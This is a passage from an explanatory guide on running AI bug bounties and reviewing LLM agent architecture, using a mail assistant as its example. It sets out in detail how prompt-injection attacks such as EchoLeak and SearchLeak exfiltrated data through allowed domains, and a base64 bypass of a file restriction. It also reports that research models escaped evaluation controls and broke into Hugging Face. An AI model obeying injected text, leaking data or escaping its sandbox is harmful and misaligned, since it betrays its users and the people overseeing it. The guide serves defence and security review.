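But the success rate per attempt is a poor guide to the danger. The researcher's flaw can be exploited in 20% of attempts, well short of OpenAI's bar. An attacker who sends a victim four such emails has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. (They may not be, since a wording that fails once on a mailbox may fail on it again.) An attacker who writes to many users gets into about a fifth of their mailboxes, and the failed attempts do the attacker no harm. A threshold makes more sense where a failed attempt alerts the victim, or where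 the attacker gets only one try.

The threshold also makes the outcome depend on when the attack is tested. An attack that works 55% of the time may work 45% of the time after a model update, even if the application's mistake hasn't been fixed. OpenAI also doesn't specify in its announcement how many attempts count, and a researcher who runs ten can miss the threshold by chance.

OpenAI may still fix problems it won't pay for, and its case-by-case clause leaves room for payment. Other companies don't need to copy its minimum success rate. The mail assistant's maker can do without one if the reporter states her own rate and includes the raw email file, because a script can send that email to a test mailbox 300 times overnight. The company then uses the measured rate in its severity rating.

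### Removing duplicates

Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw, and only if it can fully reproduce the report. It pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. Google has a similar first-reporter rule. These rules stop a researcher from collecting several bounties for one mistake. With AI products, it is difficult to decide what counts as one cause.

If one researcher injects instructions through an email and another through a calendar invitation, whether the second report is a duplicate depends on how the company defines the cause. If the cause is that the model cannot tell data from instructions, every later injection report is a duplicate of the first, and the company never pays for another. If the cause is the exact wording of the attack, a researcher can claim a new flaw by changing a comma. Researchers benefit from a narrow definition, but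 the company chooses the definition and benefits from a broad one.

One workable rule is to treat a report as a duplicate if the fix for the earlier one also stops the new attack. If the mail assistant now asks before writing to any new address, both attacks fail, and the calendar report is a duplicate. If the engineers only added a filter to incoming email, the calendar attack still works and deserves its own reward. The rule makes a narrow patch more expensive for the company than a broad one. Someone also has to run the second attack against the fix before closing the report.

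Companies sometimes close reports because a larger repair is under way. Anthropic is working on a project to fix ways around the permission prompt in Claude Code, its programming agent, and warns that it will probably close reports of them as duplicates if the project will fix them. Microsoft's AI bounty typically pays nothing for categories of report for which the company is investigating broad mitigations. Such an exclusion is reasonable for a month or two, but over a year it leaves outsiders with no financial reason to look at the weakest part of the product, so a company should set an end date for it.

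### Rating severity

Microsoft's classification depends mostly on what the attacker gains and whether the victim has to do anything. The table applies it to five reports that the mail assistant's maker might receive.

| Report | Rating on Microsoft's scale |
|---|---|
| A stranger's email makes the assistant send out private mail during an automatic morning summary | Critical |
| The same, but the user has to click a link in the summary | Important |
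| Somebody uses the model to extract another customer's confidential input | Important |
| A stranger's email makes the summary leave out a message | Content issue |
| A user gets the assistant to print its system instructions | Not in scope |

The researcher's report falls between the first two rows because her attack fires when the user asks for a summary. Microsoft's scale lowers the rating if an attack needs "some user interaction", such as clicks. But users ask for summaries in normal use of the product, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade them to do anything. The maker would do well to count only actions that the user would not have taken anyway. On that reading the flaw is Critical. Its 20% success rate bears on how soon someone will exploit it, and Microsoft considers ease of exploitation separately.

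The row about the missing message is harder to judge. If the summary leaves out a bank's fraud warning, the attacker has done real damage without stealing any data. Microsoft's category fits a chatbot, whose user can usually see that an answer is odd, but it fits a mail assistant badly because people use one to avoid reading the originals. The maker should rate a false summary by what a user who believed it would do.

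Excluding leaked system instructions from the scope of outside reports seems right, because the instructions should contain nothing secret. Storing passwords in them is a separate flaw that can be reported. 0DIN, however, pays $100 for leaked system instructions.

### Setting rewards

On 2 November 2026, OpenAI raised the rewards in its security programme. A company engineer or an accountant can work the largest example through by hand, as Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* sets it out. An exceptional flaw in ChatGPT, for instance one that lets an attacker read users' messages, has a base reward of up to $100,000. A recently launched feature brings a priority multiplier of 1.30, a high-quality report one of 1.15, and the researcher's loyalty tier a third. Punto Informatico gives no figure for the top loyalty tier, but the total of $171,925 implies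 1.15:

$$100{,}000 \times 1.30 \times 1.15 \times 1.15 = 171{,}925$$

OpenAI's second published example uses the same multipliers. According to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*, a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click would have earned $6,500 before and could now earn $51,577. The new maximum base for a critical flaw is $30,000, which multiplied by 1.71925 gives $51,577.50. The higher base accounts for a factor of 4.6 in the nearly eightfold rise, and the bonuses account for a factor of 1.7. Both totals are illustrations, and OpenAI has not reported paying either.

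OpenAI kept its maximum reward for exceptional flaws at $100,000. The largest increases were for medium, high and critical flaws, where the midpoints of the reward ranges more than quadrupled on average, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. OpenAI's rewards had lagged. Punto Informatico, for example, mentions a firm that received $5,000 for a flaw exposing private chats.

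Each multiplier buys a particular behaviour:

- The priority multiplier sends researchers to new features. Anthropic does nearly the opposite with previews and beta releases, which it treats as "non-core", presumably at lower rates, for their first month. That gives its own engineers time to tidy up, but it also discourages outsiders in the weeks when a feature is least tested.
- The quality multiplier pays for a proof that engineers can run. If a triager's hour costs £130, roughly what Sencode's day rate implies, a 15% bonus on a £1,500 reward costs £225 and pays for itself if the proof saves two hours.
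- The loyalty multiplier keeps experienced researchers from drifting to other programmes. It also pays a newcomer less for the same flaw. Without it, the exceptional report above earns $149,500.

The gap between OpenAI's two programmes is harder to defend. Quinn reports that when the Safety Bug Bounty opened in March, it paid up to $7,500, against $100,000 in the security programme. If hidden text empties a mailbox, the report belongs in the safety programme, but if a missing permission check does the same damage, it belongs in the security programme. The missing check arguably deserves more because it works every time and often against every customer, but that would not persuade the person who lost the mail and might not persuade a researcher choosing what to work on. Google avoids the problem by having a single panel compare the abuse and security tables and pay the higher amount.

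A small company can't match any of these sums and doesn't need to. Suppose the mail assistant's maker pays £5,000 for a critical flaw, £1,500 for a high one, £400 for a medium one and £100 for a low one, and that a quarter's 52 valid reports divide into 2, 10, 20 and 20 respectively. It pays £35,000 in total. The 416 hours spent handling those reports cost about £55,000 at Sencode's rate, so staff time is the larger expense, even without counting the time spent on invalid reports.

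### The flood of automated reports

Generous rewards attract people who have nothing to report, and language models have made it easy for them to write plausible reports anyway. In January 2026, the volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bug bounty. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, had received dozens of reports that showed no concrete vulnerability, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. The Internet Bug Bounty, a shared programme, temporarily paused submissions, as ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) reports.

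Junk reports account for only part of the increase. Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers in its latest bounty year, up from $17 million to 344 the year before, and submissions rose notably in the second half. The average payment per researcher fell from roughly $49,000 to $36,000. This may be because AI tools let more people find modest but real flaws. It may also be because Microsoft began rewarding flaws that used to be out of scope, which added more than 300 reports and $800,000. The published figures can't separate the two effects. In spring 2026, Google responded by raising its top Android rewards to $1.5 million and cutting payouts for its Chrome browser. Paganini (2026), in *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, interprets this as a shift towards flaws that AI tools cannot find easily.

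Every remedy turns away some honest people too.

Anthropic closes, at its discretion, AI-written reports that are false or merely theoretical, and it requires a working proof of concept from everyone. This is the fairest filter because it depends on the claim and not on who wrote it. However, it excludes researchers who find a flaw by reasoning but don't exploit it. Some flaws are also hard to prove within the rules. To prove that one customer can read another's mail, a researcher needs a second customer's account, and the rules forbid using a stranger's. Two test accounts solve this for ordinary users, but not if the flaw affects only large corporate customers, whose accounts the researcher can't buy.

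Identity checks, such as requiring a registered address or a verified name, make it harder for banned reporters to return under new accounts. But they deter people who work under pseudonyms, some of them for good reasons. Anthropic's rules also bar residents of countries under US sanctions, which is a legal constraint and does not improve report quality.

Limiting new accounts to, say, three open reports each stops mass submission and has little effect on most people. But it also holds back a researcher whose own AI tool has found 30 real flaws in a weekend, and whose reports the company would very much want.

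**Automated closing.** A model can read every report and close the ones it judges invalid. Suppose that, at the doubled volume of 520 reports a quarter, the mail assistant's maker uses a filter that closes 80% of the 416 invalid reports and, wrongly, 5% of the 104 valid ones. The filter saves about 333 hours and discards five real flaws. The saved hours are enough for a whole test engagement, which might well find more than five flaws, but the discarded ones may include the critical one. A person whose valid report is closed by a machine is also likely to publish the flaw. Some valid reports resemble spam because their writers have poor English or used a chatbot to improve it. The maker should let any reporter reopen a closed report by attaching a proof, which few bulk submitters will bother to do, and have a person read every reopened report.

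Google paid over $400,000 for more than 70 reports from its first invitational hacking event for AI products, held in Tokyo in April 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. That works out at around $5,700 a report. In the first year of its public rewards for generative AI, Google had paid about $50,000 for some 140 reports, or around $360 each. The comparison favours the Tokyo event because Google chose the participants, but the difference is still large. Invitations suit a company that already knows whom to invite, but they exclude strangers, whose reports are much of the reason for running an outside programme.

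**Ending payment** removes the motive for spam, but it also removes the income of people who look for flaws for a living. It may work for curl, since many programmers depend on the tool and will report flaws anyway, but few people would do the same for a commercial mail assistant.

For a team of eight, the best start seems to be requiring proof with each report and setting a modest cap on reports from new accounts. Both measures require some effort from an honest reporter, but neither means her report is rejected unread.

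### Replying, and closing a report as intended behaviour

Researchers are angriest when the reply to their report is that the product works as intended. Mynavi News' *AIの脆弱性とは何か、Microsoftとセキュリティ研究者の間で論争に* (2026), drawing on a report by the news site BleepingComputer, describes a dispute in January 2026 between Microsoft and a security researcher over several reported flaws in Copilot. In one of them, Copilot refused certain file types, and the researcher got round the refusal by encoding the file as base64, which turns any file into plain text. Microsoft closed the reports as out of scope under its published criteria. It said a report can be out of scope for several reasons, including that the attack crosses no security boundary or affects only the requester's own environment.

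The researcher argues that this is a vulnerability because Microsoft put the restriction there and anyone can bypass it, and another researcher agreed. Others thought the individual reports missed the point and that Copilot checked its input too loosely. Microsoft argues that a limit can exist for convenience or tidiness, and that bypassing it wrongs nobody. According to Mynavi News, BleepingComputer attributed the dispute to different definitions, since researchers call something a vulnerability when it creates a risk and Microsoft does so when an attacker crosses a boundary.

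Whether Microsoft was right depends on whom the file restriction protects. If it only spares users a confusing error, the encoding trick harms no one. If a customer's administrators rely on it to keep certain files away from the model, the trick harms them by letting employees bypass it. It's unclear from the public account which is the case. A company can prevent most such disputes by publishing which of its restrictions it treats as security boundaries. Microsoft's severity scale is useful, but it lists attacks, not boundaries.

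Companies also judge similar reports differently. Capsule Security, which sells AI security products, found flaws in Microsoft Copilot and in Salesforce's agent product, Agentforce, that let an attacker extract customer data by typing instructions into a form, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. Microsoft's flaw received a CVE number, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Salesforce addressed the issue but stressed that customers should configure the agent so that a human approves its actions. Critics replied that an agent is much less useful if a person has to supervise it. Human approval is a real defence, but if a setting is necessary for safety, the company should switch it on by default.

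Anthropic also puts some of this responsibility on users. Claude Code has a mode in which it edits files without asking, and other software on the machine may then run those files. Anthropic does not consider this a vulnerability, because the user turned the mode on. It says so openly in advance, and it may pay $100 for a report that leads it to document a risk better. Its argument holds as long as the user understood the choice. A user who clicked "always allow" to stop the mail assistant's repeated prompts did not knowingly agree to let strangers send mail from her account.

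Google's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* offer a useful middle category, the abuse risk. A vulnerability is a loophole that requires a fix, while an abuse risk is often inherent in a feature and calls for protections that stop people from exploiting it at scale. The assistant's ability to send mail is inherent in the product, so no one will remove it, but a limit on how many new addresses it can write to in an hour would reduce the damage. Even when the behaviour is intended, the report can then lead to a discussion of protections, and the reporter may get paid.

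A good reply gives the decision, the published rule behind it and the name of the person who will read an appeal. In the example, the maker tells the researcher that it reproduced her attack in 55 of 300 attempts, rated it Critical and will pay her £5,000, and it gives a date for the fix. When the maker closes a report because the behaviour is intended, it should explain who would have to be harmed for the decision to change. The researcher can then look for such a case, and will occasionally find one.

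The reply should also say when the researcher may publish. Google asks for reasonable notice but says it buys "bugs, not silence". Anthropic wants researchers to stay quiet until it gives them written permission to speak, and members of its private jailbreak programme need permission to describe even a jailbreak that the company has already fixed. A company has good reason to ask for silence while users are exposed, but not after it has closed a report as harmless, so the message closing such a report should give permission to publish it. A triager who knows that the write-up may soon be public will also think harder before closing a report as "intended behaviour".

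Publication matters more for hosted products because there are fewer official records of their flaws. OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers to flaws in software it distributes but not to flaws on its servers. If the mail assistant's maker followed the same rule, it could fix the flaw the researcher found without leaving a public record, and the makers of other mail assistants would have to discover it for themselves. Anthropic's policy at least leaves researchers free to report similar vulnerabilities to other organisations.

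## Reviewing the architecture, starting from what reports show

The mail assistant's maker has reproduced the researcher's attack, paid her £5,000 and set a date for the fix. If the work ends there, the company will have removed only one flaw. It gets much more for its money if somebody also asks what made the flaw possible and where else in its products the same conditions exist.

### Naming the cause

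Her report fits several descriptions of the cause. The model followed instructions in an email. The application did not ask the user before sending mail to an address they had never written to. The send tool was switched on for a summary request, although summarising mail does not require sending any.

All of these are correct, but the first is too broad to help, because it is true of every product built on a language model. Naming the exact wording of her email as the cause would be too narrow. A useful cause is one that an engineer can change and that somebody can look for in other places. The unneeded send tool qualifies, since the team can list every kind of request the assistant handles and check which tools each one gets. The missing question about new addresses also qualifies. The triager should write down both, because an attack may still work through one after the other is fixed.

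For its own planning, the company can group reports far more broadly than the rule for duplicates does. No researcher loses money as long as the database stores the planning group and the duplicate decision in separate fields.

Software can do some of this work. Kotsovinos and Flynn describe CodeMender, a Google agent that looks for the root cause of a code flaw using methods such as fuzzing (running a program on many odd inputs). OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook*, a guide for security teams, proposes that agents pool new scan results with existing vulnerability reports and merge the duplicates. It's less clear that either would detect the unneeded send tool, because no line of code is wrong.

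### Grouping reports and searching for variants

Suppose two people spend an hour a week sorting new valid reports by cause. After a quarter, the maker's 52 valid reports might look like this:

| Cause | Reports | Worst severity | What the team does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from outsiders can decide what leaves the mailbox | 9 | Critical | Reviews every feature that sends mail or displays model output; runs one engagement on them |
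| The server checks that a user is logged in but not what the user owns | 11 | High | Searches the code for the missing check |
| Notes taken from a stranger's email stay in memory | 3 | High | Reviews the design of the memory |
| Error pages reveal internal details | 13 | Low | Fixes them in one batch |
| Causes that appear once | 16 | High | Fixes each, and watches for a second case |

The largest group of reports gets the least attention here. That seems right, because the number of reports depends on where outsiders look, and rewards influence that. Error pages are easy to find. To find a flaw in the memory, a researcher has to plant a note in one session and check for it in another, so three reports about memory may deserve more concern than 13 about error pages.

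The team's next step depends on the cause. A missing ownership check is a pattern in code, so searching the code will find other instances. Reviewers can settle design decisions that are visible on a diagram, such as whether notes from a stranger's email should persist. When nobody knows how far a problem extends, as with the nine reports about text from outsiders, the team sends testers.

Searching for variants means listing the places where the same cause could hold and checking each one. If the assistant has eight kinds of read-only request, and 30 hours of checking turns up three more that run with the send tool, each variant takes ten hours to find. In the earlier example, a separate test team found 14 flaws. If that engagement took 300 hours, each flaw took about 21 hours. Variants take less time to find because the company already knows what to look for, but for the same reason the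 search never finds a new kind of flaw. The quarterly plan doesn't include time for this work. Three such searches and the weekly hour would need 116 hours, which could sensibly come from the 900 hours set aside for engagements.

In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft (2025) claims that it responds to every reported flaw by protecting "against the general class of issues, including variants". Outsiders can check that claim a little, because researchers have published one Copilot flaw in unusual detail, along with several related ones.

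### EchoLeak, from report to repair

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. It finds material relevant to the question and adds it to the model's prompt. In 2025 this material could include email from outside the organisation. Aim Security, a start-up, spent about three months analysing the product, according to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. In January 2025 it reported to Microsoft that an outsider could steal an employee's data by sending one email. The attack worked if the employee asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email, even if they never opened the email or clicked anything.

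Microsoft had some defences in place for the product. The table lists the boundaries that the stolen data crossed, based on the finders' own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025).

| Boundary | Defence in place | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside email enters the prompt | A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The email read like ordinary advice to an employee |
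| Outside text meets internal data | Nothing that kept the two apart | The model used internal data to carry out an outsider's request |
| The model's answer becomes a page | A filter that removes links to outside sites | The filter did not recognise every way of writing a link or an image |
| The page contacts the internet | A list of domains from which the page may load images | A Microsoft Teams service on a listed domain would fetch any address a caller gave it |
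| The user checks where an answer came from | References to the source documents | The email could get Copilot to leave it out of the references |

Ravia calls the failure in the second row an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He wants a narrower name than prompt injection because programmers could build a specific defence against stack overflows only after they had distinguished them from other memory errors. The failures of the link filter and the domain list, though, are ordinary software mistakes that a web security tester would have recognised ten years ago.

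The repair took about five months. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May and finished the repair that month. Aim published in June. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that this was very slow for such a flaw, partly because it took time to bring in the right Microsoft teams and explain the problem to them. A diagram that names an owner for each boundary would have shortened that stage, though probably not the engineering work.

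Microsoft said it had updated its products, customers needed to do nothing, and it was adding further layers of defence. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public accounts, reports that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content, and that customers can restrict Copilot's use of outside communications in some contexts. By August 2026, administrators could set a rule that stops Copilot from using external email, including mail already in the mailbox, according to *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026). That rule addresses the design itself, but customers who set it lose Copilot's help with every message from outside.

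Reddy and Gujral also matched eight defences to the steps of the attack. Separating trusted from untrusted text should make the model less likely to follow the email's instructions, but they do not expect it to stop the automatic leak. Strict limits on what the page can load should stop the leak even if the model follows those instructions. They call this mapping theoretical and state that they ran no experiments. Their reasoning looks sound, and it suggests that a reviewer with time for only one boundary should examine the one where data leaves the system.

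### Earlier and later reports with the same cause

Microsoft had seen most of this before. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw that a researcher reported in February 2024. A phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide the results in a link, which the user then had to click. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. EchoLeak worked without a click. Willison (2025), a programmer who has followed these attacks for years, called it an extended variant of something he had seen in a dozen products.

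Other companies had blocked ways for data to leak. Amazon stopped one of its business assistants from displaying links. According to Checkmarx, a security vendor, Google's Gemini does not load images from external addresses, which rules out a leak like EchoLeak there. Checkmarx also reports that Microsoft did not commit to fixing a similar leak in a different product, Copilot Chat, because it did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability.

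Related reports continued after the repair:

- ShadowLeak, in OpenAI's ChatGPT Deep Research, again began with hidden text in an email. The agent then visited a web address containing the stolen data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) sets it beside EchoLeak and points out that the request came from OpenAI's servers, so a customer watching its own browsers and computers might see nothing. OpenAI received the report in June 2025 and fixed the flaw in early August.
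- Reprompt, in the consumer version of Copilot, needed one click on a link. The security firm Varonis reported it in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026.
- SearchLeak, in the business version, was also Varonis's discovery and became public in June 2026. A link to a genuine Microsoft page carried instructions in the part of the address meant for a search query.
- CoSnitch, again in the consumer version, let a crafted link run prompts in the victim's session and expose data from connected services, according to Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)*. Varonis reported it in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on 18 August 2026.

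SearchLeak has the most in common with EchoLeak. Copilot's page could still load images only from an approved list of domains, which included Bing's. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains that Bing's image search fetches any address a caller supplies, so the stolen data left through Bing much as it had left through Teams a year before. Bing's domain was already on the list of about thirty distinct entries that Ravia printed when he published the EchoLeak research.

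A variant search after EchoLeak would therefore have meant checking which services on those thirty domains fetch an address that somebody else supplies. This is more work than it sounds because one entry can cover hundreds of services run by different teams. Nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether the company did the search and missed Bing or never did it. Varonis did look for variants. It tried the technique from the consumer product on the business one and was surprised that it worked.

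### The review, step by step

Before drawing any diagrams, reviewers decide which designs to spend time on. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) provides a quick test based on whether an agent can process untrustworthy input, reach private data or sensitive systems, and change something or communicate with the outside. An agent should have at most two of these abilities in one session, which is a continuous run that starts with a fresh context, unless a person supervises it.

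Suppose the mail assistant's next release adds a reading font, scheduled sending of messages the user wrote, and a calendar reader. The font has none of the three properties and needs no review. Scheduled sending involves private data and outside communication but no text from strangers, so the product's own security guardian can check it. The calendar reader has all three properties, because anyone can send an invitation, so it gets the full nine person-days of review. Several past reports about a feature can also move it up the list. After three reports about the assistant's memory, for example, the team would review even small changes to it.

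Next, the reviewers and the product's engineer draw the data flows, with an arrow for each movement of data and an owner's name on every box. When the product summarises mail, the mail goes from the mail server to the application, into the prompt and through the model. Many diagrams stop there, but EchoLeak is a good reason to continue to the code that turns the answer into a page, the user's browser, and every outside service the page may contact. Requests from the company's own servers need arrows too, because ShadowLeak's data left through them.

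Then they mark every input that an outsider can influence, which usually takes longer than people expect. Besides the obvious mail, attachments and web pages, these inputs include web addresses, which SearchLeak used. Tool descriptions also enter the prompt, and an outside supplier can change a tool after the user has approved it, as Microsoft (2025) warned developers of connected tools. Memory is another such input. Microsoft's researchers found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies that tell assistants to remember the company as a trusted source. These were mostly marketing, but a thief could plant instructions in the same way. United Nations University warns that instructions planted through CoSnitch survived password changes and a move to another device. In the mail assistant, any note written after the model has read a stranger's email counts as untrusted.

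The reviewers list permissions from the credentials, because the specification often describes something narrower. The assistant is specified to summarise and reply, but its credential lets it read every message the user has ever received and send anything to anyone. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may open a system without establishing which specific actions somebody has authorised. For each permission, the reviewers ask which feature needs it and for how long. Microsoft advises its customers to grant privileges only when an agent needs them and to remove them after each use.

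With these lists, writing the threat model is mostly a matter of following each untrusted input to each permission. The reviewers assume that injection will sometimes succeed, and they write down the worst result. Part of the mail assistant's threat model might read:

| Route | What the attacker gets | What stops it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's email, summary, image address | Any message the model has read | Summaries never load remote images | Links that the user clicks |
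| Stranger's email, send tool | The contents of the mailbox | Summaries run without the send tool | Requests that combine reading and sending |
| Stranger's email, memory, later session | Lasting influence on answers | No memory writing after the model reads outside text | Notes that the user asks for |
| One customer's session, another's mailbox | That customer's mail | Ownership check on the server | A coding mistake in the check |

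Reviewers choosing controls need to know which ones give a guarantee. Microsoft separates probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely, from deterministic ones, which rule out a particular attack whatever the model does. Classifiers that look for injections are probabilistic, and so is Microsoft's Spotlighting technique, which marks outside text by adding delimiters, putting a special character between the words, or encoding the whole text, and instructs the model not to obey it.

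The difference between deterministic and probabilistic controls matters most at scale. The researcher's email worked in 55 of 300 attempts. At that rate, if an attacker sends it to 1,000 users, the assistant will obey about 183 times. A classifier that catches nine in ten leaves about 18 thefts, until the attacker rewrites the email to evade it. If the assistant has no send tool when it summarises, this route allows no thefts. A workable standard is to require at least one deterministic control on every route to serious harm, and to add probabilistic ones wherever they are easy to add.

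Some risk will remain, and a named person has to accept it. For the mail assistant, an entry might record that a stranger's email can make a summary leave out another message, and that the summary screen therefore always shows the number of unread messages and links to them. It might also record that the head of product accepted the remaining risk on 3 December and that the acceptance lapses after six months. Entries without an end date tend to stay for as long as the product does.

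Finally, the reviewers list the events that should reopen the review. For the mail assistant, sensible triggers are a new kind of input, a new tool or permission, a new place that displays model output, a new domain that pages may contact, and any outside report whose cause is missing from the threat model. A new model requires measuring the known attacks again, but not a full review.

### Removing a property or asking the user

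Meta illustrates its rule with an email agent much like the mail assistant, which has all three properties. The company can remove one of them or have a person approve the agent's actions.

One way to remove untrustworthy input is to let the assistant read only mail from people the user trusts. If 24 of a user's 60 daily messages come from strangers, the assistant would ignore 40% of the mail, quite possibly the part the user most wants help with. A little untrustworthy input would still get through, because friends forward strangers' messages and lose control of their own accounts.

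The product can't work without private data, but the company can withhold that data from some tasks. For example, a session that handles a stranger's email could have access to only that email. The session could still summarise it, but could no longer check whether the email contradicts the sender's earlier messages.

The company could also stop the model from sending messages or opening web pages once it has read outside text, since a web address can carry data out. Most requests about incoming mail only involve reading, so they would still work. The restriction would break requests such as "read Ben's email and accept his invitation", but for those the assistant can write a draft and leave the user to press send, as Copilot does in Outlook.

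The alternative is to keep all three properties and ask the user to confirm risky actions. Suppose the assistant sends ten messages a day for a user, one of them to a new address. Asking about every message means 3,650 questions a year, and asking only about new addresses means 365. In either case, a user may see one malicious request, perhaps years after installing the product. If the researcher's email went to 1,000 users, about 183 would be asked to confirm. If nine in ten of them refuse, about 18 lose their mail, and if half refuse, about 92 do.

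Which figure is closer to the truth depends on habit, because people who have pressed "yes" hundreds of times stop reading the question. Browser warnings offer some evidence. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how users responded to millions of real warnings. Users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's encryption certificate but only a third of Firefox's, and through fewer than a quarter of either browser's malware warnings. The study is old and doesn't involve agents, but it suggests that users don't ignore all warnings, and that a warning's design and frequency matter a great deal. Meta lists a user "blindly confirming" a warning as one way a design that follows its rule can fail.

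So the mail assistant should lose the send and web tools for requests that only need reading, and ask the user before sending to a new address in the rest. An injected instruction could still make it send a phishing link to the user's colleagues, whose addresses are already known, and the message would pass the usual checks for forged mail because it really came from the user's account. Requiring the user to approve any message that contains a link, if the model wrote it after reading outside text, would cover most of these cases.

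EchoLeak also shows a weakness in the Rule of Two. Copilot could not send email on its own, so a reviewer who counted only its tools would have found two properties, untrusted input and private data, and approved the design. The third property, a way to send data out, was in the code that displayed the answer. The rule depends on the reviewer listing every way data can leave the system, so the diagram has to extend as far as the browser.

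Sessions cause a similar problem, because the rule applies within one session and the assistant's memory can carry untrusted text into the next.

### Designs that separate plans from untrusted text

Taking tools away works when the company can predict what a request needs. Several research designs try to give an agent all three properties and still offer a guarantee.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, published in 2025 by researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes CaMeL, a system that plans from the user's request alone. One model, which never sees an email, turns the request into a short program, for instance to find Anna's latest message, extract the meeting time and add it to the calendar. Another model reads the message, but it has no tools and can only return a value, such as a time. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each value came from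 and refuses any action that the company's policy forbids for values from that source. A malicious email could therefore supply a wrong time but could not add a step that forwards the inbox.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks and injection attacks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantee in place, according to the revised paper, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. That is a modest drop, at least on a benchmark. The drop is largest for requests such as "do whatever Anna asks in her email", because no one can write the program before reading the message. Someone also has to write the policies, and CaMeL has to ask the user about unclear cases. It can still produce a false summary, since that requires no forbidden action.

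*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* presents FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft. Each piece of content carries one label for whether it is trusted and another for whether it is private, and both labels follow the content through each tool. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives two policies that the system can then enforce: untrusted data may never influence a consequential action, and data may leave only for destinations that match its privacy label. The system asks the user to confirm only when an action would show information to somebody who could not see it before, and the request can include the source of the untrusted text. That could make these requests rare enough for people to read them.

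Once the model reads one untrusted email, everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted, and soon it can do nothing. FIDES deals with this problem by hiding some content from the planning model, which can pass that content along without reading it. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) reports that the company released FIDES in May 2026 as part of its toolkit for building agents. Developers can therefore try it on real products, but the release is not evidence of how well it protects them.

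Simpler designs suit narrower jobs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) starts from the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. It describes several ways to arrange this. An agent can choose from a fixed list of actions and never see the results, or it can fix its plan before it reads anything. Separate copies of a model can also each read one document and return an answer in a fixed form. To sort 40 newsletters, the mail assistant could use one isolated copy for each, able to answer only "keep", "archive" or "unsure". A hostile newsletter could then cause itself to be misfiled but have no other effect. Microsoft, which took part in the work, describes the patterns as deterministic protection "in specific scenarios". These do not include a general assistant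 that takes any request.

### Limiting where the agent can go

Sandboxing means running the agent's code or browser in an isolated environment that holds none of the user's files or logins and can reach few outside systems. It suits coding and research agents. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing cut permission questions by 84% in its own use of Claude Code, which also reduces the habituation problem. Sandboxing does much less for a mail assistant, because the attacker wants the mailbox, which has to be inside the sandbox.

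Sandboxes also fail. OpenAI acknowledges that in July 2026 its research models escaped the controls around an evaluation and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, using exposed credentials and a chain of vulnerabilities. Most products will not face a test this hard, but the credentials that made the break-in possible were ordinary, and a review that lists permissions should find them.

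Restricting which sites an agent can reach is the web equivalent. Google's design for the agent in Chrome, published in December 2025, limits the agent to sites relevant to its task, some of which it may read but not act on. A second model, which does not see the web pages, checks each proposed action against the user's goal, and the browser asks the user before sensitive steps such as payments. The site limits hamper open-ended tasks, where nobody knows in advance which sites will matter.

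A list of permitted sites can have the same flaw as a list of permitted image domains. Teams and Bing were both trustworthy, but both would fetch an address for anyone. Meta suggests a stricter rule for an AI travel agent, which is to open only addresses that come from trusted sources and never one the agent has put together itself. That removes the simplest way of hiding data in a link. Even careful designs of this kind can still have gaps. Willison had admired how Anthropic built Claude's web-fetching tool to prevent leaks, but in 2026 he reported that another researcher, Ayush Paul, had found a hole in it.

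### What design review misses

A reviewer looking at a diagram of Copilot in early 2025 would have seen a filter that removed outside links. The design was reasonable, but the code recognised only some ways of writing a link. SearchLeak involved a similar mistake, this time about timing. Copilot neutralised dangerous output only after it had finished answering, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived and had already sent the request that the output triggered. Varonis advises cleaning the output at the moment the page displays it. Since SearchLeak, reviewers should ask when the cleaning happens, but a tester using a browser would find the problem even without thinking to ask.

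Products also move away from the design that the reviewers approved. An engineer adds a domain to the image list to fix a broken logo, or a supplier changes a connected tool. No single change looks like a new architecture, so nobody calls the reviewers. The mail assistant's maker can catch some of these changes by having the build system block any change to the domain list, the tools or the permissions until a reviewer has looked at it. It can't do this for changes inside other companies' services.

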